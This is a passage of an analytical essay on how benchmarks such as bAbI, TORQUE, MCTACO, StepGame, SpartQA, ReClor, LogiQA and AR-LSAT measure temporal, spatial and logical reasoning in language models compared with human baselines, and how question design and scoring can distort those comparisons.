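If events are points on a line, one event can be earlier than another, later, or simultaneous with it. On a map, one place can be west of another, east of it, or neither, and also north of it, south of it, or neither, which makes nine combinations. Someone guessing at random would get a third of the order questions right but only a ninth of the map questions, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

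The same rules of inference apply to temporal and spatial questions. A reader can reverse a relation (if the bus came before the ferry, the ferry came after the bus) or chain two together (if the port is south of the island and the hotel is south of the port, the hotel is south of the island). Either kind of question may also be unanswerable from the text. If a text says only that a bus and a taxi arrived before the ferry, a reader can't tell which came first.

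Viewpoint further complicates spatial questions. If Dara faces the sea with the ticket office on the left, a passenger facing the port from the incoming ferry sees it on the right. Whether the bus came before the ferry does not depend on viewpoint.

Stories also give readers more help with time than with space, because writers usually narrate events in the order they happened but follow no comparable convention when describing where things are. A model could therefore answer many questions about the order of events by assuming that whatever comes first in the text happened first.

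### The bAbI tasks

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a collection of 20 tasks with short stories generated by a simulation. Each task tests one skill, and three of them deal directly with time or space. The last column below gives the accuracy of the paper's best memory network, a neural network that stores the sentences of a story and looks up the relevant ones.

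| Task | What the story states | Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Julie was at school yesterday, in the park this afternoon and at the cinema this evening | Where was Julie before the park? | School | 99% |
| Position | A red square is on top of a blue square, and a triangle is to the right of the blue square | Is the red square to the left of the triangle? | Yes | 65% |
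| Path finding | The kitchen is north of the hallway, and the den is east of it | How do you go from the den to the kitchen? | West, north | 36% |

The network had 1,000 training examples for each task. Even with 10,000, it scored below the 95% pass mark on both spatial tasks. Weston and colleagues suggest that it needed a way to search through possible arrangements.

After a correction for guessing, the network did about equally well on both types, solving roughly 30% of the position questions and 32% of the path-finding questions. Without the correction, path finding looks much harder, because the position questions have yes/no answers and guessing alone would score about 50%. A random guess at a route succeeds only one time in 16 if every route has two moves in any of four directions, as in the examples.

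The time task was also easier because "yesterday", "this afternoon" and "this evening" are positions on a common scale, so the reader only has to sort them. The spatial stories give only relations between pairs of things. This difference has little to do with time itself. A spatial task with house numbers (the school at number 3, the park at 10, the cinema at 22) might have been just as easy, and a time task with only "before" and "after" might have been much harder.

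By 2020 a newer network scored 98% on position and almost 100% on path finding. *StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) found that test items repeated from the training set contributed much to these scores. For position, 23.2% of the test items were repeats. For path finding, 80.2% were, when comparing only the question and the sentences needed to answer it.

### Order

The ferry passage supports three kinds of temporal question.

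| Kind | Question | Answer | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Which came first, the ferry's departure or Dara's arrival at the port? | The departure | Infer it from the fact that Dara missed the ferry |
| Duration | How long did the crossing take? | 85 minutes | Measure the time between two events |
| Dating | Where was the ferry at 10:30? | At sea | Place a given time between two events |

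Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) built *TORQUE*, a dataset of questions about the order of events, because existing datasets had practically none. Trained online workers read two-sentence passages from news articles, marked all the events, and wrote questions such as "What happened before a woman was trapped?" The answer is the full list of events that fit, which may be empty. The dataset contains about 21,200 questions on 3,200 passages.

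Workers wrote half of the questions by changing the time expression in an existing question so that the answer changed too. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "He ate his breakfast and went out." The answer to "What happened after he ate his breakfast?" is "went", but a model could give this answer without understanding "after", because the sentence contains no other event. Questions about what happened before or during breakfast have no answer in the sentence. A model that ignores the temporal word will answer "went" all three times, so it gets one of the three questions right but fails the group as a whole.

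Some models of the time made this mistake. When Ning and colleagues asked what happened before, after and while the woman was trapped, a version of BERT trained on SQuAD-style questions answered "a landslide" each time. Questions in SQuAD rarely depend on words like "before" and "after", and a typical one would ask what the woman was trapped in.

Ning and colleagues then trained several models on TORQUE itself. The table compares the best of them, RoBERTa-large, with one of the researchers, who answered 100 test questions. A group counts as correct if F1 is at least 80% on every question in it.

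| Measure | Person | RoBERTa-large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 95.3% | 75.2% | 20 points |
| Exact match | 84.5% | 51.1% | 33 points |
| Groups correct | 82.5% | 34.5% | 48 points |

The gap between the person and RoBERTa more than doubles from the first row to the last, as the person's score falls by about 13 points and RoBERTa's by about 41. F1 gives credit for naming some of the right events, so a model can score points on every question in a group without telling the questions apart. More training examples of the same kind would probably not have helped RoBERTa much, because it did almost as well when trained on half as many.

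A model could get a TORQUE question wrong by misreading "might" or "not", even if it gets the order of events right. Researchers often describe the relation between two events with one of 13 labels, such as the label for an event that begins before another and ends during it. In a sample of 200 TORQUE questions, 94 asked about something these labels cannot express, such as what might happen after an event or what had not happened before it.

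*BeDiscovER* (2025) reports more recent scores on event order for a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. On one test of temporal relations, the model reached an F1 of 34.5% when it answered immediately and 37.6% when it reasoned first. These scores come from a "without context" version of the test, so they are a poor guide to how well even this model orders events in a full passage.

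### Duration and dating

A text often leaves out how long something took, because readers can guess. In *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (2019), Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues tested such guesses with a dataset called MCTACO. It has 1,893 questions, each about a single sentence, on five subjects: how long events last, their typical order, when they usually happen, how often they happen, and whether a state is permanent. The reader marks each of several candidate answers as likely or unlikely.

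In one example, a company chairman comments on a deal, and the question is how long the chairman spoke. Thirty minutes and one hour are likely answers, while twenty seconds and nine hours are not. BERT failed to distinguish one hour from nine hours. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate speaking with the word "hour" rather than with a range of plausible lengths.

A question counts as correct only if the reader marks every candidate answer correctly. One expert did this for 75.8% of a 100-question sample, while the best version of BERT did it for 42.7% of the whole test set. Zhou and colleagues did not expect the expert to reach 100%, because the reference answers reflect what most people find plausible and any one person may disagree.

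This all-or-nothing scoring, like SCOP's marking of evidence, is harsher on questions with more parts. Duration questions have 9.4 candidates on average, and permanence questions have 3.1. A model that judged 90% of the candidates correctly on both types would get about 37% of the duration questions and 72% of the permanence questions fully right.

MCTACO tests knowledge more than reading, because its writers had to avoid questions that a phrase in the sentence would answer. The same may be true of many newer tests. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) examined the common assumption that temporal reasoning divides into arithmetic with dates and an understanding of how events relate. They found that scores on temporal benchmarks depended mainly on knowledge, rather than on quantitative or logical reasoning, and concluded that the tests largely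 reward models for remembering how time typically works. BERT's fairly good scores on QuAIL's duration questions fit this pattern.

Relying on what is typical fails when a case is unusual. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models predicted which of two tasks would take them longer. The questions concern the models' own work, not events in a passage, but the results for different types of task pairs show how a rule of thumb can mislead.

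| Pairs | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The task that seems more complex is not the slower one | 18% | 55% |
| Durations almost equal | 60% | 80% |
| All pairs, including some that match different kinds of task | 46% | 58% |

On the first kind of pair, GPT-5 scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that it consistently chose the task that looked more complex. But the percentages fit a test of only 26 pairs, 11 of them of the first kind, so the comparison between the two models means little.

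Questions that include a date offer a different shortcut, since the same date may also appear next to a wrong answer. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a question containing both "January 20, 2001" and "exactly half a year". A model answered "Bill Clinton", whose presidency ended on that date, apparently because it matched the date and ignored the half-year. The paper also compares questions with one answer, several answers and no answer. GPT-4o did well on all three kinds, while the older GPT-3.5 and Mixtral did notably worse on questions with no answer.

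People led by a wide margin on questions about typical durations in 2019 and about the order of events in 2020, but the models they beat are now long outdated. The newer temporal results above cover only models, so they can't show whether people are still ahead. People are unlikely to lead where the text gives explicit dates, since DROP includes questions that compare dates and o1 made no errors on a cleaned sample of DROP. If people still lead on any temporal questions, groups of contrasting questions are a good place to look, because the gap was widest there.

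### Chains of directions

A chain of spatial relations is easiest to follow with coordinates. Suppose A is north of B, B is east of C, and C is south of D, with each step one unit long. The question is where A lies relative to D.

1. Put C at (0, 0).
2. B is east of C, so B is at (1, 0).
3. A is north of B, so A is at (1, 1).
4. C is south of D, so D is at (0, 1).

A and D are equally far north, and A is one step further east, so A is east of D. A reader who mistakes east for west in the second step puts B at (−1, 0) and A at (−1, 1), and answers "west" despite handling the other two relations correctly.

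The answer also depends on all steps being equally long. In ordinary English, A might be two miles north of B while C is one mile south of D, which would put A to the north-east of D. StepGame, the dataset that Shi and colleagues built to improve on bAbI, avoids this problem by placing everything on a grid.

Each StepGame story contains 1 to 10 relations in shuffled order, worded using phrases collected from online workers. The test stories also contain irrelevant relations. The answer is always one of eight directions or "overlap". Ignoring irrelevant relations and differences in wording, there are 10,400 possible items with one relation and more than 23 million with two, so longer stories are very unlikely to appear in both the training and test sets. Shi and colleagues found no stories with more than one relation in both sets.

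The table shows accuracy by number of relations. TP-MANN is the network Shi and colleagues designed for the task. The GPT-4 scores come from *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), and the GPT-5.1 scores come from *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026). The last row shows the accuracy a reader would have if they handled each relation correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes and no lucky guesses.

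| Reader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP-MANN | 86% | 60% | 50% | 37% | 31% | 21% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 100% | 70% | 55% | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | – | 85% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | – | – | – | – | 58% |
| 95% per relation | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% | 60% |

GPT-4 got every one-relation question right, so it understood the direction words. It had trouble combining relations, but writing out the steps removed much of that difficulty. All of GPT-4's scores are multiples of 5, which suggests as few as 20 questions per column, and the tests may have differed in their prompts and irrelevant relations. GPT-5.1's lower score on ten relations therefore isn't evidence that newer models are worse.

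GPT-5.1 lost more on long chains than its accuracy on single relations would predict. With 99% accuracy per relation, it should still have answered about 90% of the ten-relation questions correctly. Long stories are also harder because the reader must find the relevant sentences and put them in order before combining the relations. In *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 did very well when given the assembled chain, so its errors on the full stories may have come largely from assembling the chain rather than working out the geometry.

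Even the number of steps a question requires is less certain than the column headings suggest. Shi and colleagues describe picking two members of the chain at random for each question. In a chain of ten relations, two random members are only four steps apart on average. *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) instead describes a clean version of the dataset in which a ten-step question comes with exactly ten facts, all of them needed.

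Rajpal and colleagues had a model extract the spatial relations from a story, used an ordinary program to place everything on a grid, and then had the model answer from the grid. This improved accuracy on StepGame by up to 42%. Because a program built the grid, much as software computed NAQANet's sums, the improvement shows how much models gain from help with the arrangement, not that they had learned to work it out themselves.

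Training models on single spatial relations doesn't seem to teach them to combine those relations. In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), small models trained on one-step direction questions scored 13–15% on StepGame, about the same as before training and barely above the 11% expected from guessing. Training on a table showing how relations combine raised the score to 18%.

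Shi and colleagues call StepGame trivial for humans but give no human score. Most people could probably draw even a ten-relation chain correctly, but they might lose track after a few relations if they had to work in their heads. The size of any human–machine gap would therefore depend on whether people could take notes.

### SpartQA

For *SPARTQA*, an earlier dataset with human scores, Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2021) had two students describe pictures of three blocks containing coloured shapes, then write questions that readers had to answer from the description alone. The students deliberately left out some objects and relations so that readers would have to infer them. Sometimes the description doesn't give enough information, and the right answer is "do not know". For example, if a blue circle is above a triangle and a square is to the left of the triangle, the square may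 or may not be to the left of the circle, because "above" need not mean directly above.

The researchers also generated a much larger set of descriptions and questions automatically. The table shows accuracy for trained graduate students and for XLNet, the best of three language models on most question types. For the last column, the researchers replaced some of the words for shapes, colours, sizes and relations without changing the reasoning required.

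| What the question asks for | People, student-written | XLNet, student-written | People, automatic | XLNet, automatic | XLNet, words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The block that contains an object | 92% | 73% | 85% | 98% | 85% |
| The relation between two objects | 95% | 57% | 90% | 95% | 92% |
| Which of two objects fits | 92% | 50% | 94% | 97% | 91% |
| Yes, no or do not know | 91% | 40% | 90% | 80% | 79% |

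XLNet beat people on three of the four types of automatically generated question, but trailed them by 19 to 51 points on the student-written ones. Both sets tested spatial reasoning, so a single score for that skill would depend mostly on who or what had written the questions. XLNet was trained on over 90,000 automatically generated questions and only about 600 written by students. Its score on the first type fell 13 points when the vocabulary changed, which suggests that it had learned some of the program's wording along with the geometry.

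XLNet found the yes/no questions hardest, and on the student-written ones it did worse than always giving the most common answer (54%). Mirzaee and colleagues suspect the cause is words such as "all" and "any", which require checking several objects. If so, part of the difficulty is logical rather than spatial. The human scores are approximate because they come from only 100 questions in each set, and the percentages for the student-written set are consistent with just 12 to 43 questions per type.

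### Layout and viewpoint in 2026

In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared people with more recent models on 3,892 spatial questions about written descriptions of scenes. Many of the descriptions include distances and angles. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5% overall, 15 points below people. The table shows some of the 17 tasks.

| Task | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Gap |
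|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how hands and objects interact | 71.5% | 27.8% | 44 points |
| Working out the layout of a scene | 80.0% | 44.5% | 36 points |
| Counting objects across several views | 73.4% | 38.9% | 35 points |
| Judging directions | 81.2% | 57.6% | 24 points |
| Mental rotation | 68.0% | 45.0% | 23 points |
| Drawing up a map | 26.8% | 8.3% | 18 points |
| Planning a path | 95.0% | 89.0% | 6 points |
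| Taking another person's perspective | 71.2% | 72.7% | −1 point |
| Detecting how the observer or an object moved | 83.0% | 92.8% | −10 points |

People therefore still led on text-only spatial questions at the start of 2026, but not on all of them. Their largest lead was on questions about how hands and objects interact, and the next two largest were on tasks that require combining several views into one arrangement. In the counting task, for instance, a mixer in the middle of the north view may be the same mixer as the one at the left of the east view, and a reader who misses this counts it twice. Gemini got some answers wrong because it identified the overlaps correctly but then added up wrongly. Gemini 3 Flash is no longer among the strongest models, so the lead may have narrowed since.

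*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the near-tie on perspective. It tested 13 models on descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89% of questions about single objects, but only about a quarter of those that required a change of viewpoint. *SpatialText* (2026) also describes perspective-taking as the biggest difficulty for models. But this doesn't necessarily mean that people do better. The native speakers in Pan and colleagues' study got none of the viewpoint questions right in any of the eight languages, and about 41% of the questions about how a scene changes after an action. In English, GPT-4o scored 32% on the viewpoint questions and 52% on the questions about actions.

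Pan and colleagues conclude that text overloads people's working memory as well as being too hard for models. But the conditions were unusually hard on people, who could not take notes and were marked wrong for skipped questions. There were also as few as three participants per language. Some of the viewpoint questions for models had yes/no answers, so random guesses would sometimes have been right. People's score of exactly zero therefore suggests that they skipped many of the questions, or that their sample contained only the harder kinds. In the study by Guo and colleagues, people scored 71% on perspective questions, so they can answer such questions from text under other conditions.

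Models can also use their own output as notes. When Pan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason before answering, its English viewpoint score rose from 10% to 43%. Asking Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, to do the same lowered its score by 16 points. A fair comparison would give people paper, and Pan and colleagues plan to run tests in which both people and models can take notes.

### Why two labels are better than one

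Averaging such different results can hide both strengths and weaknesses. On a test with equal numbers of Guo and colleagues' layout and motion questions, people would lead machines by about 13 points, which doesn't reflect the gap on either task. Adding questions about time would make the average even harder to interpret, because a reader can often use general knowledge to guess how long a speech lasted, but not whether an invented hotel lies east of an invented port.

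This evidence does not prove that models reason differently about time and space, because the clearest contrast, in bAbI, compared times on a common scale with places that the reader had to work out. A better experiment would present the same chain of relations in two versions, one about boats that leave before or after one another and one about houses further up or down a single street. Both versions would have one dimension, the same number of steps and the same chance of guessing correctly. If scores were equal, the extra difficulty of ordinary spatial questions would probably come from the second dimension, from viewpoint, or from the lack of a natural order for describing places. Annotators could record these features alongside the label, and note whether the text gives positions or only relations.

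## Logical questions

In the 2022 experiment, logical questions were more common among the questions that were hard for models, but the label covers several tasks. Some require deduction. In many others, the reader judges what would make an argument more or less convincing without proving or disproving its conclusion.

### What the label covers

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *ReClor*, sorted the 1,000 test questions of their dataset into 17 types. The table puts related types together.

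| What the reader does | Types in ReClor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judges what would affect an argument or explain a result | strengthen, weaken, evaluate, explain | 30.4% |
| Finds or matches a flaw or a pattern of reasoning | identify a flaw, match flaws, match structure | 17.8% |
| Finds what an argument takes for granted | necessary and sufficient assumptions | 14.4% |
| Describes an argument | main conclusion, role, technique, dispute | 13.4% |
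| Finds what the passage implies or best supports | implication, most strongly supported | 10.2% |
| Identifies or applies a principle | principle | 6.5% |
| Something else | others | 7.3% |

Only the implication questions, 4.6% of the total, are plainly deductive. In sufficient-assumption questions (3.0%), the reader works backwards from the conclusion to find a premise that would make it certain. A necessary assumption is one that must be true for the argument to hold. For example, one passage argues that slash-and-burn farming will permanently destroy tropical forests, which assumes that the forests don't grow back. The reader can test this by supposing that they do grow back, and the argument then fails. But the argument might be weak even if the assumption is true.

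### From premises to answer

One weakening question is about DNA fingerprinting, which compares a pattern in a suspect's genetic material with a sample from a crime scene. Supporters assume that the characteristics in a pattern are independent, and so claim that a chance match is extremely unlikely. The reader has to choose the fact that casts most doubt on this claim.

1. Independence allows the supporters to multiply. If one person in 100 has each of three characteristics, one in a million has all three.
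2. The reader therefore looks for a reason why the characteristics might occur together.
3. The correct option is that the population contains subgroups whose members share certain sets of characteristics. If the three always occur together in a subgroup, a match there could be as common as one in 100.

The other three options concern the skill of laboratory technicians, the accepted theory behind the patterns, and the use of similar techniques to trace diseases through families. None of them gives a reason to doubt the odds. The correct option doesn't prove the supporters wrong, because the odds might still be very long, but it is the best of the four. Choosing it takes some knowledge of probability that the passage doesn't supply.

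In an implication question about monsters, the passage says that all horrific monsters are threatening, and that a physically harmless monster is horrific if it inspires revulsion. The correct option is that monsters that are physically harmless, psychologically dangerous and revolting are threatening. Such monsters are horrific by the second premise and therefore threatening by the first. The psychological danger is a distraction. One wrong option reverses the first premise to claim that all threatening monsters are horrific.

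Working out an arrangement from rules is also deduction, but with more possibilities to track. *AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) collects 2,046 such puzzles, known as logic games, from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In one, five students play in a recital. Ginny must play before Fernando, Kevin before both Hakim and Juanita, and Hakim immediately before or after Fernando. The question adds that Juanita plays before Ginny and asks what could be true. The order must start with Kevin, Juanita and Ginny, followed by Fernando and Hakim in either order, so only one of the five options, "Fernando performs fourth", is possible. This puzzle would also fit under temporal questions, as would many of the 42.5% of AR-LSAT questions that involve ordering.

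### ReClor's easy and hard halves

ReClor contains 6,138 questions, over 90% of them from real papers of the LSAT and the GMAT, a business school admission test. Yu and colleagues removed one wrong option from each question, leaving four. Ten graduate students each answered ten test questions and averaged 63.0%, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

To find questions that could be answered without seeing the passage or the question itself, the researchers trained five language models on the answer options alone. They trained each model four times from different random starting points. A question went into the EASY set if any one model answered it correctly all four times. The EASY set contains 440 of the 1,000 test questions, and the HARD set contains the other 560.

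| Reader | All | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 63.0% | 57.1% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, options only | 43.2% | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa | 55.6% | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on RACE first | 65.1% | 78.9% | 54.3% |

The last version of RoBERTa beat the students by 2 points overall, but that small gap combines a 22-point lead on the EASY set with a 13-point deficit on the HARD set.

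The split probably exaggerates this contrast, because the researchers used models like RoBERTa to make it. The HARD set contains the questions that such models tended to get wrong, whatever the reason, and RoBERTa's options-only score on it is even below the 25% expected from guessing. Four copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so they may all make the same lucky guess. If RoBERTa could identify the answer to some questions from the options and guessed the rest, its overall score of 43.2% would mean that it identified about 24% of the answers, well below the 44% of questions classed as EASY. Different models may have found different clues, but some EASY questions are probably there by luck. The students' scores are consistent with 24 correct answers out of 42 on EASY questions and 39 out of 58 on HARD ones, so the difference could easily be chance.

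On the HARD set, the largest models did poorly at strengthening and weakening arguments and at identifying the role of a statement. They did better at finding the main conclusion and matching the structure of an argument. If the types are spread evenly over the two sets, though, the HARD set has only about 20 main-conclusion questions and 18 role questions. Yu and colleagues give no student scores by type, so these differences don't show on which types people were further ahead of the models.

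### LogiQA and the logic games

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) concentrated on deduction in *LogiQA*. They took 8,678 four-option questions from China's civil service examination and had them translated into English. They sorted the test questions into five types, assigning some questions to more than one.

| Type | Typical premise | Share | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | All P are Q | 30.8% | 55.0% |
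| Sufficient condition | If P, then Q | 27.6% | 17.1% |
| Necessary condition | P only if Q | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Conjunctive | Both P and Q | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Disjunctive | Either P or Q | 18.5% | 22.7% |

RoBERTa scored 35.3% overall and did worse than guessing on four of the five types. Some of its mistakes seem to come from misreading as much as from faulty logic. One passage says that a dam downstream would keep salmon out of a bay, and that the bay is now full of salmon. RoBERTa answered that there was a dam, apparently because it missed a "not".

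The scores by type may be wrong, however. Multiplying each type's share by its accuracy and adding the results gives 35.3%, exactly the overall accuracy. The sum should be higher, because a correct answer to a question with two labels counts twice. Either RoBERTa got every question with more than one label wrong, which is unlikely even for a model that guesses, or the calculation credited each correct answer to only one type. Crediting only one type would make the others look harder than they were, which could explain why so many scores are below 25%.

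Three postgraduate students averaged 86.0% on 500 of the questions, again with no breakdown by type. Liu and colleagues also report a human "ceiling" of 95%, counting a question as correct if any of the three got it right. If the students had made their mistakes independently, all three would have missed only about 0.3% of the questions. All three missed the same 5%, so some questions were probably misleading or faulty.

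On the logic games, ten undergraduates with no LSAT training scored 59.7% and RoBERTa scored 23.1%. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. Zhong and colleagues also built a program that translated the rules into formal statements and searched for every arrangement that satisfied them, but it scored only 30.9%. Much of its low score came from the reading it had to do before the search. The main problems were that its formal language couldn't express some rules and that it failed to identify some people or positions in the text. It also lacked everyday knowledge, such as that 9:00 a.m. is in the morning.

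The difficulty of a game for people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for models. In *Lost in the Logic* (2024), most of the models did about as well on grouping games as on sequencing games, though people find one type much harder than the other. However, GPT-4 did best on games with many if–then rules, which people also find easier.

### Newer models

Machines now score well above people on these tests. *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023), a collection of logic tests later updated with newer models, reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 93.8% on ReClor and 92.4% on AR-LSAT. Both scores are more than 30 points above the students'. The ReClor comparison is slightly inexact because QwQ answered the development questions and the students answered test questions. ReClor had also been public for years, so the model may have seen some of the questions in training.

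*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) used an LSAT from April 2025, after the training data of all the tested models ended, to avoid questions the models had seen in training. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly. The five strongest models scored between 94% and 100% on the 50 logical-reasoning questions.

On ten older tests, the same five models scored 98–99% on logical reasoning and 96–99% on reading comprehension. Two much smaller models scored 54% and 57% on logic and 61% and 73% on reading, so only the weaker models showed a clear difference between the sections. Turning off step-by-step reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lowered their logic scores by about 4 points each. GPT-5's reading score fell by 3 points, and Claude's barely changed. Ku does not divide the logical questions into types, and there would be little to compare, because GPT-5 missed only about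 six of the 633 logical questions on the older tests.

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives scores by type of reasoning on LogiEval, a harder and broader set of questions. Its 6,235 questions come from admission, civil service and aptitude tests in English and Chinese. The table shows the range of scores for seven models from early 2025.

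| Reasoning | What the reader looks for | Questions | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | What must be true | 3,681 | 73–78% |
| Inductive | What the evidence makes likely | 1,214 | 79–86% |
| Abductive | The best explanation | 961 | 77–88% |
| Analogical | A matching relation or pattern | 379 | 83–91% |

Deduction was the lowest-scoring type for six of the seven models, although one might expect machines to do best at it. The types also differ in format and source, so the kind of reasoning may not fully explain the gap. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 73% on syllogisms (short arguments from two premises) and from 81% to 90% on questions that ask the reader to analyse an argument. Small differences in the results mean little, because DeepSeek-R1's scores average 79.4% when grouped by type of reasoning and 82.4% when grouped by question format, even though both groupings cover essentially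 the same questions.

### Changing what the premises say

People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, the conclusion of "All ferries are boats, and some boats are slow, so some ferries are slow" is true but doesn't follow, because the slow boats might all be rowing boats. Conversely, "All boats can fly, and ferries are boats, so ferries can fly" is valid, but its conclusion is absurd. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes such "content effects" as well documented in people and cites several studies that found them in language models.

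Researchers can separate logic from belief by rewriting the premises. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) negates familiar statements, for example by stating that all men are immortal. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares syllogisms where logic and belief conflict to ones where they agree.

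| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |

Belief made a large difference to the weaker models and almost none to the strongest. Evidence that has no bearing on an argument's validity can have a similar effect. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), models judged valid arguments more accurately when given evidence for the conclusion and less accurately when given evidence against it.

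Exam questions usually have realistic content, so a reader can often use general knowledge instead of the premises. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the premises from questions in an updated version of LogiQA, and accuracy was still 52.1%, about twice the level of guessing. The paper's own test fills logical forms with unrelated sentences. In one example, either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and in both cases fertilizers contain phosphorus. The reader must judge whether the final statement is true, false or uncertain given the premises.

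GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on JustLogic and people averaged 73.0%, but only 18 people took part, and each answered seven questions. On the 42 questions that people answered, DeepSeek R1 was the only model with a statistically significant lead over people. Chen and colleagues point out that even GPT-5.5 fell short of the best participant, who answered all seven questions correctly. Someone who is right 73% of the time would get all seven right about one time in nine, so about two perfect scores would be expected among 18 such people.

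People are also sensitive to wording. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models the same everyday reasoning problems and found that changing a single word could raise or lower the accuracy of both.

### Which people to compare with

The human baselines for logical questions come from very different groups.

| Test | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | Ten undergraduates without LSAT training | 59.7% |
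| ReClor | Ten graduate students | 63.0% |
| JustLogic | 18 participants | 73.0% |
| LogiEval, argument analysis | Past exam candidates | 85.2% |
| LogiQA | Three postgraduates | 86.0% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't rank the groups, but scores clearly depend on who takes the test. In *Human-Level Reasoning* (2025), professors did markedly better than students on the same kind of logic problems. Using crowdworkers doesn't easily solve this problem, because although they did well on questions about ReClor's passages in the 2022 experiment, other crowdworkers had written those questions.

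Untrained students are a reasonable baseline for testing whether a model can match an educated reader who hasn't prepared, but a poor one for measuring what people can do at their best, since LSAT candidates often study for months and models have learned from enormous amounts of text. Against the best candidates, the gap on the LSAT is about zero rather than −30 points. GPT-5 made one mistake on the 2025 test and still earned the top score of 180, which some people also achieve. Most candidates score lower, and even those admitted to Harvard Law School have a median of 174.

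Scaled scores like these cannot show whether trained people are better at deduction or at weakening arguments. LogiEval's data could help, because they include the percentage of exam candidates who answered individual questions correctly. Liu, Ding and colleagues compare people and models at only a few levels of difficulty, with seven model answers at each. Six of the seven answers were correct at the level where 18% of people had succeeded, and none were correct at the level where 63% had. A wrong answer key could explain the second result. After checking the questions that every model missed, researchers could use the full data to calculate the gap between people and models for each type of reasoning. This would be more informative than another overall score.

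## Does a low score on a type show a failure to reason?

Suppose a model answers 90% of factoid questions correctly but only 60% of numeric ones. It is tempting to conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic, but that conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The label "numeric" names one skill, arithmetic.
2. Nobody can answer these questions without that skill.
3. The model gets them wrong because it lacks the skill.
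4. The questions are a fair sample of numeric questions.

Each premise can fail on its own. If the ferry passage stated the length of the crossing, a reader could answer "How long did the crossing take?" without subtracting. A model that does subtract might answer "1 hour 25 minutes" and lose the point because the reference answer is "85 minutes". If the writers kept only questions that an earlier model got wrong, a score of 60% is weak evidence of how well a model answers ordinary numeric questions.

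The premise about labels is doubtful, because the types overlap and annotators often disagree about which one fits. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, had the same problem while building a test of simple tasks for language models. They began with five broad areas, such as logical reasoning and visual perception, but found in a trial set of 500 prompts that a single prompt often mixed several skills. They replaced the areas with 23 narrower categories.

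### Answering without the skill

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested how well a program could do on 12 datasets using two simple tricks. One trick is to read only the first few words of the question. The other is to look for the answer in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Both work on "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one date, November 2014, and the sentence with that date also mentions Sony, hackers and e-mails.

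On SQuAD, the program BiDAF had an F1 of 77.2% with full questions, 44.6% with only the first four words and 14.9% with only the first word. On some multiple-choice datasets, programs hardly needed the question. On MCScript, which has two options per question, another program scored 75.5% with the full question and 70.9% with only its first word.

The researchers then called a question hard if the program scored zero on it when given only its first two words and the answer lay outside the sentence most similar to the question. Scores on the hard questions were much lower in almost every dataset, but the definition caused part of the drop. On MCTest the program got 4.3% of the hard questions right, while guessing would give 25%. It had scored about 34% on the whole test whether it saw the full question or only two words. Removing the questions it got right from two words therefore removed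 many of those it would have got right with the full question, much as the answer-only split of ReClor did.

To see what the hard questions required, Sugawara and colleagues labelled 720 questions by hand, 30 easy and 30 hard from each of the 12 datasets. Hard questions required outside knowledge more often than easy ones in 10 datasets, and required combining sentences more often in 10. But these labels correlated only weakly with BiDAF's scores, at −0.29 for outside knowledge and −0.12 for combining sentences, so they account for about 8% and 1% of the variation. For the program that answered multiple-choice questions, no skill correlated significantly with the score. The only label that did was "unsolvable", for questions that the passage doesn't answer.

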